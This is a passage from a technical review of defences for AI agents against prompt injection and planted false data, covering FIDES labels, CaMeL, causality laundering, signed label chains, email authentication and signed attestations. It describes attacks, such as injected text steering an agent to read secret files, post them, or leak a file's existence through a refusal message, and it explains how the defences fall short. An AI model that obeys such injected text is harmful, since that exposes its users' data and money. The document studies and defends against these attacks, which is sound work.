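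| Average | 84.0 | 44.4 | 60.8 |

The paper's main reported gain, 16 points, is the difference between the last two columns. FIDES scores about 23 points lower than an agent with no protection. Both models are from 2024, and the improvement from GPT-4o to o1 suggests that newer models would handle variables better and recover some of the loss.

FIDES is meant to refuse some of these tasks, so a better model would not recover all of the loss. Many of the bank tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as scheduling a payment or updating the customer's details. Once the agent has opened the file, the conversation is untrusted and the policy blocks the payment. Other failures were mistakes by GPT-4o. In one chat task, it listed all the channels although the user had already named the right one, and the untrusted list needlessly lowered the conversation's label.

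The researchers left constrained answers out of the benchmark because few of its tasks needed them. The results therefore support hiding data and checking labels but provide no evidence about releasing yes/no answers.

### The Agent Framework and CaMeL

Microsoft ships FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. According to Microsoft's documentation, FIDES works only in Python so far, and developers turn it on by attaching one configuration object to an agent. By default, the framework hides untrusted results in variables and blocks any call that breaks a policy. A developer can have it ask a person instead of blocking the call. To test a configuration, a developer can also turn enforcement off while still tracking labels.

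Each tool's declaration can bar it from running in an untrusted conversation and set the highest confidentiality level it accepts. In Microsoft's example, an injected instruction tells the agent to read a file of secrets. The tool that posts comments accepts only public data, so the framework blocks it from posting the file.

The framework labels a result "untrusted" and "public" if the developer forgot to label its source, which Microsoft calls secure by default. The "untrusted" label is cautious about integrity, but "public" is the least restrictive confidentiality level, so data from an unlabelled salary database could pass a check meant to stop private data from leaving. Developers who handle confidential data should change the default confidentiality label.

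The framework's quarantined model answers one question at a time and has no tools. All its answers are labelled untrusted, and the documentation describes no exception for yes/no answers. Microsoft's engineering post lists constrained answers among its future directions. For now, a developer who wants the exception has to write the check and decide what the answer may influence.

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind presented in 2025, addresses a weakness in the Dual LLM pattern. Hiding text from the planning model protects the choice of steps, but a step can still receive a wrong value, as with the account number in $VAR2. Willison explains that CaMeL turns a user's request, such as one to send Bob the document he asked for at the last meeting, into a program in a Python-like language, then checks the inputs and outputs of each step so that data goes only where it should. Chinaei (2026) notes in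 *Causality Laundering* that CaMeL requires developers to build the agent differently, whereas they can add a monitor to an existing agent at the point where it calls tools.

### Four routes to endorsement

None of these designs can establish that page C's account number belongs to B. For that, A needs a check whose result depends on whether the claim is true.

A format check takes little computation and can run on every message. It is enough for data that can do harm only by being malformed or by containing instructions, such as a delivery date that A's staff will see on a calendar. It can rule out some errors in an account number, but it cannot justify labelling the number "trusted". Software that looks for prompt injections cannot justify that label either, because a false account number contains no injection. Costa and colleagues mention that an operator might mark a document as trusted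 after such a scan, but they warn against relying too heavily on probabilistic detectors.

Confirmation from an independent source is much stronger evidence. An employee at A can call B on the number already in A's records. Suppose that 19 in 20 such notices are genuine, that B confirms a genuine one with probability 0.98, and that a false one gets through the call with probability 0.01. After a confirmation, the odds that the notice is genuine are

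(19 : 1) × (0.98 / 0.01) = 1,862 : 1

These figures are invented, but they show why a call gives stronger evidence than a format check, which would leave the odds at 19 to 1. The calculation holds only if the source is independent. Asking a second agent that has also read page C adds no evidence, and neither does calling a number printed on the page.

How well human approval works as a check depends on what the person sees. An approval screen should show the old and new account numbers, where the new one came from and whether anyone has called B. If it instead shows a summary written by the quarantined model, page C's author may have influenced the text the reviewer uses to decide.

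A separate validator is a program that applies a fixed test. It might take only a supplier's number and an account number, and check with the bank whether the names match. Nothing on page C can change the test, because the validator receives no free text and contains no language model. Chinaei calls this kind of upgrade declassification and considers it an open problem for agents, since the validator has to be outside the model's influence and hard to manipulate. He suggests granting declassification as a permission for particular values or transformations, with a record of each use. A's validator could then endorse one account number for one supplier, but not the rest of the message.

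### Keeping attackers out of the decision to release

A sound check can still fail if untrusted data determines when the system uses it. Under robust declassification, a rule from work on confidentiality, data from an attacker must not determine what a system releases. For example, the agent may send B the purchasing forecast if an employee at A tells it to. But if the idea of sending it arose after the agent had read B's message, the agent may not release the forecast on its own, even if the request sounds reasonable.

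FIDES implements the rule with the integrity label. Its policy for sending email first checks whether every recipient may read the data. If any recipient may not, the email can be sent only if the call to send it came from a trusted conversation. The FIDES researchers reason that such a release must be intentional, because no outside text could have prompted it.

That assumption places too much trust in the model, which may misread a harmless instruction. If Alex's company labels internal mail as trusted, for example, this policy would let Alex's agent send Marco the sales figures from Priya's email. A stricter policy, which the researchers use for adding people to calendar events, requires both a trusted conversation and authorised readers. It would stop the reply to Marco, but also releases that the user intended.

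Endorsement needs the same protection. Page C must not determine which telephone number A calls, which checks A's software runs, or how many times it may retry after a failure. If the category "delivery date" in step 4 leads to a lighter check than "change of bank details", an attacker will try to get the quarantined model to classify the message as a delivery date. A can prevent this by attaching the strict check to the action, so that any change to a supplier's account requires a call, whatever the message's category.

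### Approval fatigue and coarse labels

Human approval works less well the more often it is needed. Willison expects users to learn to click "OK" as fast as possible, and Microsoft's post makes a similar point about vigilance. Neither source gives measurements, but the workload alone is a problem. If A receives 300 supplier messages a day and a careful review takes two minutes, reviewing them all takes ten hours a day. If only six change bank details, A can review those in 12 minutes and leave the rest to format checks.

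The content of the approval request also matters. In the Agent Framework, an approval prompt names the blocked tool and the label that caused the block. Microsoft acknowledges that this is coarse and plans to explain the reason for each request better. For A, "untrusted data in payment call" is much less useful than "this account number came from a web page and differs from the one on file".

Many unnecessary approvals arise because data was labelled too coarsely when it arrived. The example agent in Microsoft's documentation puts an issue's title, body and author into one item with a single label, so the author's name becomes untrusted along with the text, even though it comes from GitHub's own records. In one office task in the FIDES benchmark, the agent had to find a link to reset a password. It couldn't find the right one because the labels did not distinguish trusted senders from untrusted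 ones. Mail servers can authenticate a sender's address, so an operator could label that field separately from the body.

Coarse labels can also be too permissive. Under GitHub's rule that private repositories are trusted, any outside text pasted into one skips the quarantined model. This is more dangerous than the error that can arise when Costa and colleagues infer who may read an email from its sender and recipients. If someone has shared the email more widely, the inferred label is too strict, which only makes the agent more cautious. Splitting a record into fields helps only if someone knows where each field came from.

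### What a refusal gives away

A blocked call can also leak information. Chinaei gives the example of an injected instruction that tells an agent to read a protected password file. The policy engine refuses with a message that access was denied, not that the file was missing, so the agent learns that the file exists and emails this to the attacker. The agent never received any protected data, so the email call has no label to inherit. Chinaei calls this causality laundering. An attacker could repeat it with many file names to map what a system contains.

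When FIDES blocks a call, it notifies the planning model so that the model can try another way to finish the task. This notification creates the opening. Whether the email is sent depends on the policy. The strict rule for consequential actions would stop it if the agent had read the injected instruction openly, because the conversation would then be untrusted. The more permissive rule for email would let it through unless the refusal itself had a confidentiality label.

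Chinaei's monitor, ARM, records each refusal, links it to the next tool call and blocks that call. In three hand-built scenarios, one of them a case of causality laundering, ARM stopped attacks that a simpler monitor missed. The simpler monitor was not FIDES, and the tests did not use a language model. The paper also does not measure how often ARM would block harmless calls. Taken literally, the published procedure could block every tool call after the first refusal, because each blocked call counts as a new refusal and is linked to the next call. Chinaei also warns that ARM can miss an attack that waits several steps before sending the information out.

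An easier precaution is to give the same reply whether a record is missing or forbidden. If A's agent asks for B's contract file and gets "not available", it cannot reveal whether the file exists. A's staff can find the real reason in the log, but the agent will have more trouble recovering from mistakes because it cannot tell whether to correct a file name or ask for permission.

### False claims without instructions

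Most of these defences target text that tells a model what to do. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Composable Trust for Language Models*, also considers outside text that is simply wrong. His proposal ranks each input by the channel it arrives on:

operator's instructions > user's request > retrieved documents > web pages

Ordinary software outside the model decides which task to perform and whether to allow any action, using only the higher-ranked inputs. Shkolnikov proved this by checking 8,729 combinations of inputs and then showing that the result holds for inputs of any length. The proof covers actions but not what the model writes.

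For the text itself, the system uses two measures that he could only test. First, the model rewrites each lower-ranked input as plain statements without commands, a step he calls passivation. Second, the software puts each input in a marked block with its rank, and tells the model to prefer higher-ranked sources and to name the source of any fact found only on the web. Shkolnikov tested the combination on one model, Gemma 4 26B, with material he had not used for tuning. The table gives the percentage of cases handled correctly:

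| Test | Model alone | With the system |
|---|---|---|
| Resists injected instructions | 27 | 94 |
| Does not repeat a planted false fact | 67 | 82 |
| Follows the higher-ranked source in a conflict | 52 | 100 |
| Names the web as the source of a fact | 0 | 92 |

The first row gives the paper's main result, which an attacker who adapted to the defence lowered from 94% to 87%. The quality of ordinary answers fell by about 4%. The second row is the one that matters for page C, but its evidence is weak. Shkolnikov reports that 67% and 82% are not statistically distinguishable, given the small number of cases.

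The system's instructions help explain the smaller gain. Under them, the model must leave out any checkable claim that does not serve the request, but it must not judge whether a claim is true. The first rule removes a false statistic slipped into an unrelated summary. But when an employee asks for B's new account number, the number on page C serves the request, so the rule does not exclude it.

The ranking helps more if A already has an account number for B in its own records. The model should then keep the old number and ignore the one on the web page, as it did in all 40 conflict tests. It would do the same even if B really had changed banks, because the rule depends only on the source's rank. If B is a new supplier, A has no earlier number to compare, so the system can only report that the account number comes from a web page. The employee then knows to call B before paying.

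## Cryptographic label chains

An employee at A could judge page C's account number more easily if B's message showed where the number came from. B can send that information as a label chain, which is a series of signed records. Each record ties a label to its data and to the records for the sources of that data. A can then check some of B's labelling without access to B's systems. Email has had a published design for a signed chain between organisations since 2019, and the reasons engineers now give for retiring it also apply to agents.

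### The label record

Label chains rely on the same kind of fingerprint, or hash, that A keeps in its log. Nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same hash. The signer computes a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If B signs the hash of a summary together with a label, A can detect a change to either.

A label record adds the history of the data. B's record for the summary might look like this:

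```
data:         hash of the summary
label:        trusted
vocabulary:   B's label policy, version 3
step:         summarise
time:         Monday 10:40
parents:      hash of the record for page C
signature:    by B's summariser, over all the lines above
```

The vocabulary line identifies the definition of "trusted" that B used. The parents are the records of everything the step drew on, so a summary of three pages has three parents. Data that B takes in from outside has an intake record with no parents.

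As in enclawed's log, each record contains the hashes of the records before it, so nobody at B can later change page C's label without breaking the link to the summary's record.

An endorsement gets its own record, with the same data hash, a higher label, the old record as its parent and a note of the check that justified the change. B should sign endorsements with a key that its language models cannot use. Otherwise a page that manipulates the summariser could also get itself endorsed.

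### When A accepts a label

A accepts the label on a piece of data only if the chain passes four checks:

1. Every signature verifies with a key that A accepts, and the hash in the newest record matches the data A received.
2. Every parent record is present.
3. No record has a higher label than its lowest parent, unless it is an endorsement by a signer whom A allows to raise labels.
4. No record has a higher label than the ceiling A has set for its signer.

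For a record r that is not an endorsement, the last two checks are

label(r) ≤ min(labels of r's parents) and label(r) ≤ ceiling(signer of r)

If a check fails, A treats the data as untrusted. To compare labels, A needs a table that translates B's vocabulary into A's levels. A also treats labels from vocabularies it doesn't know as untrusted.

A sets the ceilings by deciding whom to believe, and about what. A might accept the label "trusted" from B's finance department for changes to B's account, but accept nothing above "untrusted" from B's web reader. Without ceilings, any key that A accepted for one purpose would work for every purpose.

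This record and its acceptance rule combine parts of published schemes. The signed hashes and the ordered chain come from email, the methods for binding labels and naming vocabularies come from military and network standards, and the third check is the lowest-level rule from Biba's work. The ceilings resemble the limits that Jaggard and colleagues put on what each attestor may say. No adopted standard appears to exist for signed label chains on agent data. The Model Context Protocol has none, and SEP-1913 is only a draft.

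### The example, run twice

Suppose B's intake software correctly records page C as untrusted. B's summariser then signs its summary as trusted, perhaps because text on the page manipulated it:

```
record 1:   intake       page C     untrusted    no parents
record 2:   summarise    summary    trusted      parent: record 1
```

Both signatures are valid and the summary matches its hash. But the summary's label is higher than page C's, and the chain contains no endorsement, so A's check fails and the summary stays in the compartment. If the message had carried only the word "trusted", A could not have detected the problem.

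Now suppose B's list of trusted sites includes the one that hosts page C, so the intake software labels the page "trusted". The summariser follows the rules and gives its summary the same label. A has set the ceiling for both of B's programs at "trusted".

| A's check | Summariser raises the label | Intake mislabels page C |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures and data hash | pass | pass |
| All parents present | pass | pass |
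| No higher than the lowest parent | fail | pass |
| No higher than the signer's ceiling | pass | pass |
| Level A uses | untrusted | trusted |

In the run with the intake mistake, A accepts a false label even though every signature verifies. A could have prevented this by setting a lower ceiling for web pages that B takes in, but it would then also refuse B's correct labels on web pages. The right ceiling depends on how carefully B labels what it takes in, which the chain does not measure.

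After a loss, A can still use the records to find which of B's keys signed the false label and to search its store for everything else that descends from record 1.

### Earlier schemes for binding and translating labels

Armed forces that share documents have long needed labels that stay attached to data. NATO's STANAG 4774 defines an XML format for confidentiality labels. Each label gives a classification and names the security policy that defines its terms, and it can add categories such as the countries that may receive the document. STANAG 4778, a companion standard, defines how to bind the label to the data. The label can go inside the file, in a wrapper that also contains the data, or in a separate file that refers to the data, and a signature can cover the binding. These standards help A determine which data a label covers. However, they deal with who may read a document, and an ally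 still relies on the originator to have classified it correctly.

RFC 5570, *Common Architecture Label IPv6 Security Option (CALIPSO)* (StJohns, Atkinson and Thomas, 2009), defines a sensitivity label carried in each network packet. The label includes a 32-bit number called the Domain of Interpretation, which identifies the set of definitions in force. Level 3 in one domain may have nothing to do with level 3 in another, so a receiver discards packets from any domain it has not been set up to handle. The specification is meant for closed networks of trustworthy machines. The label's only built-in protection is a checksum, which catches accidental damage but not forgery.

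*Securing Distributed Systems with Information Flow Control* (Zeldovich, Boyd-Wickizer and Mazières, 2008) presents DStar, a system that translates labels between machines that do not fully trust each other. Each machine runs a program called an exporter, which handles all labelled messages to and from other machines. The exporter converts the local operating system's labels into a shared form. In this form, the name of each category (a kind of tag) includes the public key of the exporter that created it, so only that exporter can issue permissions for the category. That exporter can sign certificates naming other exporters it trusts with the category. Exporters do not send secret data to machines that lack the necessary permission.

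No central authority assigns the labels in DStar, and an attacker who takes over one machine can misuse only the categories that others entrusted to that machine. A could adopt the same arrangement with B, so that A's exporter would translate B's category "account confirmed" into a local label only if A had chosen to allow it. DStar controls where labelled data can go and who may vouch for it, but it cannot test whether B confirmed the account.

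### The Authenticated Received Chain

The nearest thing to a deployed label chain between organisations is the Authenticated Received Chain (ARC), which mail systems attach to email. ARC is meant to fix a problem with forwarding. Mail servers authenticate a message mainly through SPF, in which the sender's domain publishes the network addresses that may send its mail, and DKIM, in which the domain signs the message. A third system, DMARC, requires at least one of these checks to pass for a domain that matches the one in the visible "From" address, and lets the domain's owner ask receivers to reject messages that fail.

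Suppose an employee at B writes to a trade association's mailing list, and A subscribes. The list's server forwards the message from its own network address, so SPF fails. It also adds a footer, so B's DKIM signature no longer matches the text. As a result, the message looks forged to A's mail server.

Andersen, Long and colleagues (2019), in *The Authenticated Received Chain (ARC) Protocol*, let the list vouch for what it saw before making its changes. The list adds a set of three fields to the message:

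| Field | What the list puts in it |
|---|---|
| ARC-Authentication-Results | Its assessment of the message on arrival, such as "DKIM passed" |
| ARC-Message-Signature | A signature over the message as the list sends it on |
| ARC-Seal | A signature over the ARC fields added so far, including its own |

If the association's message passes through another forwarder that uses ARC, that forwarder adds a set with the next number, up to a limit of 50. A's server then validates the chain:

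1. It checks that the sets are numbered without gaps and that each has all three fields.
2. It checks that no earlier server reported a broken chain.
3. It checks the newest message signature against the message it received.
4. It checks every seal, from the newest to the oldest.

Older message signatures may fail without breaking the chain, because each forwarder may change the text. Forwarders can never continue a broken chain, and A's server must treat the message as if it had no chain.

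If the list records "DKIM passed" for a forged message, the chain is still valid. Andersen and colleagues state that the accuracy of an assessment does not affect the chain's validity. They compare the assessment to testimony, because no later server can repeat the check the list made on arrival. They also warn that ARC identifies some of the handlers but does not assess whether they deserve trust. The run where B mislabels page C has the same gap.

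### Why engineers want to retire it

In *Reclassifying ARC as Historic*, Adams and Levine (2026), neither of whom wrote the original specification, propose retiring ARC. They agree that its cryptography worked and sum up its main lesson as "Signatures Are Not Trust". To act on a chain, a receiver had to decide whether to believe each signer in it. On the open internet, that would have required a reputation system covering thousands of forwarders, and nobody built one that worked during the experiment's ten years. Even early adopters fell back on lists of approved forwarders, which were useful between partners and within groups of companies but did not scale to the whole internet.

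Receivers also had to set their own rules for partial chains, conflicting assessments and the number of hops to accept, so two companies could treat the same message differently. Attackers had a reason to break into or imitate an approved forwarder, or to send their mail through a forwarder that checked little.

ARC also didn't record changes to a message. A valid chain could show A that the list had handled the message, but not whether it had added a footer or replaced a bank account number. Adams and Levine now advise operators to use ARC only for diagnosis or inside a single domain, where it has always been useful because one operator controls all the servers.

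These conclusions rest on operators' reports, without figures. Seth Blank (2026), who helped write the specification, objected at first. He told the working group that Google and Microsoft had adopted ARC and found it valuable, and he asked for data from them before the group retired a standard in use. After hearing from colleagues, he wrote in *Proposed Recharter to Conclude the ARC Experiment* (Blank, 2026) that he was "more comfortable" with retiring ARC before a successor was ready. That message carried a set of ARC fields from Google. Another participant complained that nobody had gathered data on where ARC worked and failed.

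The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, has since taken up the proposal. Its charter page, *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting & Conformance (dmarc)*, gives the working group one task, moving ARC to "historic" status, and states that ARC had "neither noteworthy uptake nor sufficient impact". The group adopted the draft on 22 April 2026, and at the end of July it was still discussing whether there was consensus. It aims to request approval by 30 November 2026. ARC remains an experimental protocol until the IETF approves the change.

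The lack of a reputation system matters less to company A than it did to mail providers. A purchasing agent with 200 suppliers under contract can keep a table of 200 ceilings, much like the lists that worked between partners. An agent that reads anything on the web would face the same problem as ARC's receivers.

### What DKIM2 changes

The proposed successor is a new version of DKIM. Clayton, Chuang and Gondwana (2026), in *DomainKeys Identified Mail Signatures v2 (DKIM2)*, keep the chain of signatures but require each system that changes a message to include a "recipe" for undoing the change. Suppose B's message has ten lines and the mailing list adds a two-line footer. The list's recipe for the body would be

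{"b": [{"c": [1, 10]}]}

which tells the receiver to copy lines 1 to 10. A's server rebuilds the original, computes its hash and compares it with the hash B signed. If the list had also replaced the account number in line 6, its recipe would have to restore the old number. Otherwise the hash would not match and verification would fail.

DKIM2 lets A check B's signature itself, whereas under ARC A had to trust the list's report that the signature was valid on arrival. The new draft excludes from its signatures the field in which servers record their authentication results, because those results are meant for use only inside the domain that produced them. The design thus sends evidence across the domain boundary for the recipient to check, but not another domain's verdict on it. The draft also excludes SIO-Label-History, a field in which mail systems can record changes to a message's security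 label, so DKIM2 would not protect a label chain kept there.

Each signature also covers the addresses of the sender and recipients at that hop. The sender's domain normally has to match a recipient's domain from the previous hop, so B's message to the association's list can be forwarded only under the association's name. Someone who copies the message and sends it elsewhere either breaks the sequence or has to sign as a forwarder.

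A scanning service that removes a malicious attachment may not want to include it in a recipe. The service can instead declare that nobody can rebuild the earlier body. The message then doesn't pass full verification, and the receiver has to decide whether to accept it anyway. It might do so because it has a contract with the service, for example.

A pass still means only that the message took a plausible route and that nobody made undeclared changes. Clayton and colleagues state that it does not show whether the declared changes are harmless. They expect receivers to judge the systems that made changes by their reputation, so DKIM2 reduces but does not remove the problem of deciding whom to believe. The November 2026 revision of the specification is still a draft, and DKIM2 has no operating record comparable to ARC's ten years.

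### Missing, replayed and revoked records

If somebody deletes page C's record from B's chain, the summary's record still contains the hash of the deleted record, so A's software detects that a parent is missing. If somebody deletes the whole chain, the summary arrives without a label, and A already treats unlabelled data as untrusted.

A new chain started from scratch is harder to detect. Someone can copy the account number out of the summary, discard the records and enter the number as new data. DKIM2 also lets a system discard all the existing fields and begin a new chain, but the system must then be entitled to use the message's "From" address, which makes it harder to pass the new chain off as somebody else's. This can happen at B without an attacker, because B's supplier database drops labels. An agent that reads page C's summary from the database may create an intake record for trusted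 internal data. The new chain is valid but contains no record of page C. B can prevent this by storing the original record with the database entry, or by labelling everything from that database as untrusted.

A genuine record can also mislead if someone resends it. Suppose B endorsed an account number in January and closed the account in May. In June, an attacker who has a copy of the January message sends it to A. The signature, hash and parents are still valid. A can guard against this if the signed record names A as the recipient and gives an expiry date. A also needs to keep a list of the records it has already acted on, so that one record can't authorise two changes.

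A message doesn't pass DKIM2's full verification if any signature was more than 14 days old when the receiving server accepted it, although the receiver may still choose to deliver it. The limit exists partly so that servers can safely discard the information they keep for spotting repeats. At 300 supplier messages a day, A would need only about 134 kilobytes to store 14 days of 32-byte hashes. The limit would not suit every label, because a delivery date may remain useful for months, while a confirmation of bank details may need to expire within days.

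Revoking a stolen key does not show which records were signed before the theft. Suppose a thief takes B's signing key on Wednesday and B revokes it on Friday. B's records from Monday are genuine, but the thief can also write "Monday" in a new record, because the only proof of the time is a signature with the stolen key. A can trust the date on a record if it logged the record's arrival before Wednesday. It should reject the others, including genuine ones that arrived later, and ask B to sign them again.

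Under DKIM2, a check returns a permanent error if the key has been revoked or has disappeared from the domain's public listing. That works for email because servers normally check a message on arrival. But A may need to check a label record a year later, after B has routinely replaced its keys, so A should keep the public key and the result of its first check with each record.

A revocation also affects whatever A has already derived from the data. If A's agent used B's summary to write a report and a payment schedule, the records of both documents trace back to the summary's record. A's software can follow the hashes forward to find both documents and lower their labels, but it can't recall a payment already made.

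### What a chain reveals about its sources

For A to check B's work, B has to show where its data came from. Andersen and colleagues note that an ARC chain can contain network addresses and domain names that identify people. A label chain could expose more, such as B's suppliers, its internal tools and the hours when its staff approve things.

Replacing the sources with hashes does not fully hide them. If A suspects that B's quotation is based on a price list from D, and A has a copy of that list, A can hash it and compare the hashes. B can prevent this by adding a long random number to each document before hashing it and disclosing the number only to people allowed to check that source. Even then, the number of parents and the times of the steps remain visible.

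Email has the same conflict. When DKIM2 returns a delivery failure through a forwarder, the forwarder has to remove the address it sent the message to and restore the earlier version, so that the original sender doesn't learn where the mail went. Similarly, a blind-copy recipient's address may not appear in other recipients' copies.

B could also leave out the history and send one record in which it vouches for the result. That protects its sources completely, but A can no longer compare the result's label with the parents' labels and must rely only on its ceiling for B. As a compromise, an auditor whom both companies accept could inspect the full chain and sign a statement that the labels follow the rules. A then has to trust the auditor's competence, but B doesn't have to show its sources to a customer.

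### Records for the output of a language model

DKIM2's recipes work because mailing lists make small changes that a computer can reverse exactly, but nobody can rebuild a web page from a three-sentence summary. A could ask for page C and compare it with the summary, or run a model on the page again, but another run may produce different wording. The hash in the summary's record proves only that A has the summary B signed, so A needs a separate check that the summary is faithful to page C.

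The list of parents is also less certain, because nobody can reliably tell which parts of the input shaped a model's answer. If the model lists the parents, text on page C could cause it to omit that page. A would then receive a valid record that lists only trusted parents.

The safe rule, as with label propagation, is to count everything the model received. If an agent reads 40 items one after another and each record repeats the full list, the session needs 1 + 2 + ... + 40 = 820 references. Naming only the previous step and the new item in each record reduces this to about 80, so storage stays manageable. However, one untrusted page still lowers the label of everything after it unless B splits the work into separate processes.

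Some influences on a model's answer are not in its input. The training data shaped the answer, but a record can name only the model's version and can't list the documents it was trained on. An earlier decision may also have determined what the model read. Suppose page C persuades one of B's agents to look up the account number in an outdated file. The agent starts a new process, which reads only that file and reports the number. If the record lists only the file, it shows a trusted parent and no trace of page C. B can close this gap by also treating the request that started the process as a parent.

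B can also have a program outside the model keep the list. The program would record each input before the model reads it, and sign the list with a key that the model cannot reach. A manipulated summariser could then no longer leave page C off the list. But A has only B's signature as evidence that this program was running and received every input.

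## Signed attestations about servers, agents and processing steps

An attestation, meaning a signed statement by a named party that something is so, can give company A some of the evidence that supplier B's label chain lacks. A signed label describes a piece of data, whereas the attestations below describe a server, a processing step or a program:

| What the signer vouches for | Example | What it leaves open |
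|---|---|---|
| A server's standing | A's agent may use B's supplier directory for internal data | Whether the directory's answers are true |
| A completed step | B's finance department confirmed the account by telephone | Whether the employee made the call properly |
| The software that ran | B's server ran version 3 of the summariser | Whether the summariser read a true page |

### Admitting a server

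When A's agent connects to B's server, web encryption confirms that the agent has reached the intended address, and an OAuth token confirms that the user may use the server. Neither shows whether A has approved the server as a source of tools. *Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) adds a check for this. Metere wanted his company's assistant to use Google's servers for Gmail, Calendar and Drive without giving the model every tool on them.

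Under his scheme, each server publishes a small signed file at a fixed location. The file for B's supplier directory might contain:

```
id:            B's supplier directory
publisher:     supplier B
version:       2.3
clearance:     INTERNAL
capabilities:  mcp-server
hosts:         B's directory server
signer:        B's server key for 2026
signature:     over all the lines above
```

Before the first tool call, A's software makes eight checks and refuses the server at the first failure:

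1. The file is readable and describes an MCP server.
2. The file names a signer and has a signature.
3. The signer's key is in A's trust root.
4. The key has not expired.
5. A allows this key to vouch for the stated clearance.
6. The signature verifies.
7. The clearance is at least as high as the call requires.
8. If the file lists hosts, the server is one of them.

A trust root is the set of keys that a verifier accepts, along with the claims it accepts from each key. Check 5 enforces the limits on those claims. If A accepts B's key only up to INTERNAL and B publishes a file claiming the higher level RESTRICTED, A's software rejects the file even though the signature is genuine. The stricter of the product's two versions locks the trust root at startup, so an injected instruction cannot add a key later. The other version runs the same checks but only warns when one fails.

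The clearance concerns confidentiality and uses the same kind of ranks as enclawed's classification scheme. It specifies which data A's agent may send to B's directory, but a server with the highest clearance can still return a false account number. If B signed the file, the file is B's claim about its own server, and it counts only because A chose to accept B's key for that level.

For each server it admits, A keeps a list of the tools its agent may call, and the software blocks calls to any other tool before sending anything over the network. A could allow the directory's search tool and leave out a tool that edits supplier records. If B adds new tools, A's agent cannot use them until somebody at A extends the list.

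A case involving Google's servers inspired the design, but those servers publish no clearance file. Metere's software therefore connects to them through an add-on that has its own signed description, skips the clearance checks and logs that it skipped them. The approval comes from whoever signed and installed the add-on, not from Google.

Metere's company, Enclawed, ships this mechanism and ran the tests itself. All 48 tests passed. In the adversarial tests, the software refused 31 disguised tool names and 12 defective files. Metere then had a language model, Llama 3.2, generate attacks in bulk, and the software refused all of them, comprising 27,025 distinct tool names and 14,378 distinct forged files. The bulk results add little evidence because the software accepts only exact matches with the list of tools and the model had no signing key, so an attack could have succeeded only through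 a programming error. The smaller set of tests was more informative because it showed that an earlier version accepted a genuine file copied to a different server. Check 8 now prevents this, but the list of hosts is optional, and a file without one remains valid wherever somebody copies it.

The main limit, which Metere acknowledges, is that the mechanism does not control the content that crosses an admitted connection. B's directory could pass all eight checks, A's agent could call a permitted search tool, and the answer could still contain page C's account number. Maloyan and Namiot's signed certificates for servers have the same limit.

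Metere leaves the detection of tools that change after admission to separate monitoring software. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, proposes a stricter rule for agents. An agent's certificate contains a hash of its complete list of tools, and the agent keeps its access only while

hash of its tools now = hash on its certificate

Any new or altered tool breaks the match until a person or organisation authorises it. But the hash for a closed-source tool covers only its public description, so a vendor could change its code without anyone noticing.

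The clearance file has no expiry date of its own, and in June 2026 Metere listed online revocation as future work. If someone steals B's signing key, A has to remove the key from its trust root or wait for the key to expire. Removing it from a locked trust root requires restarting the software.

### Requiring proof of a completed step

A may want its software to refuse any change of bank details until somebody has confirmed the new account. If the software only asks the agent whether that has happened, a misled agent can wrongly answer yes. *Authenticated Workflows* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026) describes a system in which a policy can require a signed record of the earlier step. In the paper's example, a rule allows a data export only after an anonymisation tool has signed a record that it finished.

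Every agent and every tool in the system has its own signing key. A call goes through four stages:

1. The caller signs the operation, its arguments and the identifier of the policy that applies.
2. A checking program at the receiving tool verifies the signature and confirms that nobody has substituted another policy.
3. The checking program compares the call with the policy, including any signed records that the policy requires.
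4. The tool runs and signs its result, and the system adds a signed record of the completed step to the session.

Numbered calls stop an attacker from replaying an old one. Steps can also form a sequence. In one of the published policies, the report tool requires a record that the analysis has finished, and the email tool requires a record that the report has finished. For A, the rule might be:

```
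tool:      change a supplier's bank account
requires:  telephone confirmation
           approval by finance
```

When several policies apply to one call, the system combines them so that each can only add restrictions:

allowed tools = allowed₁ ∩ allowed₂

forbidden tools = forbidden₁ ∪ forbidden₂

required records = required₁ ∪ required₂

If A's head office requires telephone confirmation and the purchasing department requires approval by finance, a change of bank details needs both, and the department cannot drop head office's rule. However, a missing policy adds no restrictions, so if somebody forgets to write head office's rule, the system applies only the department's. Operators therefore need a basic rule that forbids consequential tools by default.

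A record of a step must also identify what the step was applied to. The published example policies specify only which record is required, such as "analysis done". If A's agent handles two suppliers in one session, such a policy could let a telephone confirmation for supplier D authorise a change to B's account. A can prevent this by including the supplier and account number in the signed record and having the policy compare both with the requested change.

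The record does not show how well anyone carried out the step. An anonymisation tool might remove customers' names but leave their telephone numbers, and its signed statement that it has finished would still be accurate. An employee might call the number printed on page C instead of the one in A's files. A policy should therefore require a record of a specific procedure, signed by a party that A trusts to follow it.

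Rajagopalan and Rao report that their system stopped every attack in 174 test cases without blocking anything legitimate. Rajagopalan works for MACAW Security, whose software the paper describes, and the two researchers wrote the tests. The 174 cases are variations on 11 attack patterns across different agent frameworks, so they provide less independent evidence than 174 unrelated cases would. They also don't report how many of the cases were legitimate requests, which makes the absence of false alarms hard to interpret.

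The researchers also recreated the attack through GitHub's MCP server. In their version, a malicious issue causes the agent to read credential files, and a policy that forbids access to those files blocks the attack. That policy would not have stopped Invariant Labs' original demonstration, in which the agent leaked private repositories that its owner was allowed to read. The system enforces the operator's policy, but the operator still has to foresee which combinations of permitted actions are harmful.

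The security proofs assume that attackers cannot forge signatures, that the checking programs run correctly, and that the central services holding the key register, policies and logs are trustworthy. Trusting these services is reasonable inside one company. But when A and B share a register, whoever runs it can decide which key counts as "B's finance department". The paper describes central services that several organisations can share, but each organisation then has to trust the operator.

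Signing takes about 0.1 milliseconds, verifying a signature takes slightly less, and the complete check of a local tool call takes under a millisecond. An optional check by a language model adds 150 to 500 milliseconds.

### Hardware evidence of the software that ran

B's signature on a record shows that somebody used B's key, but an administrator at B, or at the cloud company that B rents from, could have replaced the program that signs. Some processors can provide evidence against this. They run a program in a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the operating system and the cloud operator cannot read or change. A process called remote attestation then lets an outsider check what is running there:

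1. The processor computes a hash of the program it has loaded, called a measurement.
2. It signs the measurement with a key protected by the hardware, together with details such as the firmware version.
3. A verifies the signature and compares the measurement with the one it expects.
4. A sends its data, or accepts a result, only if they match.

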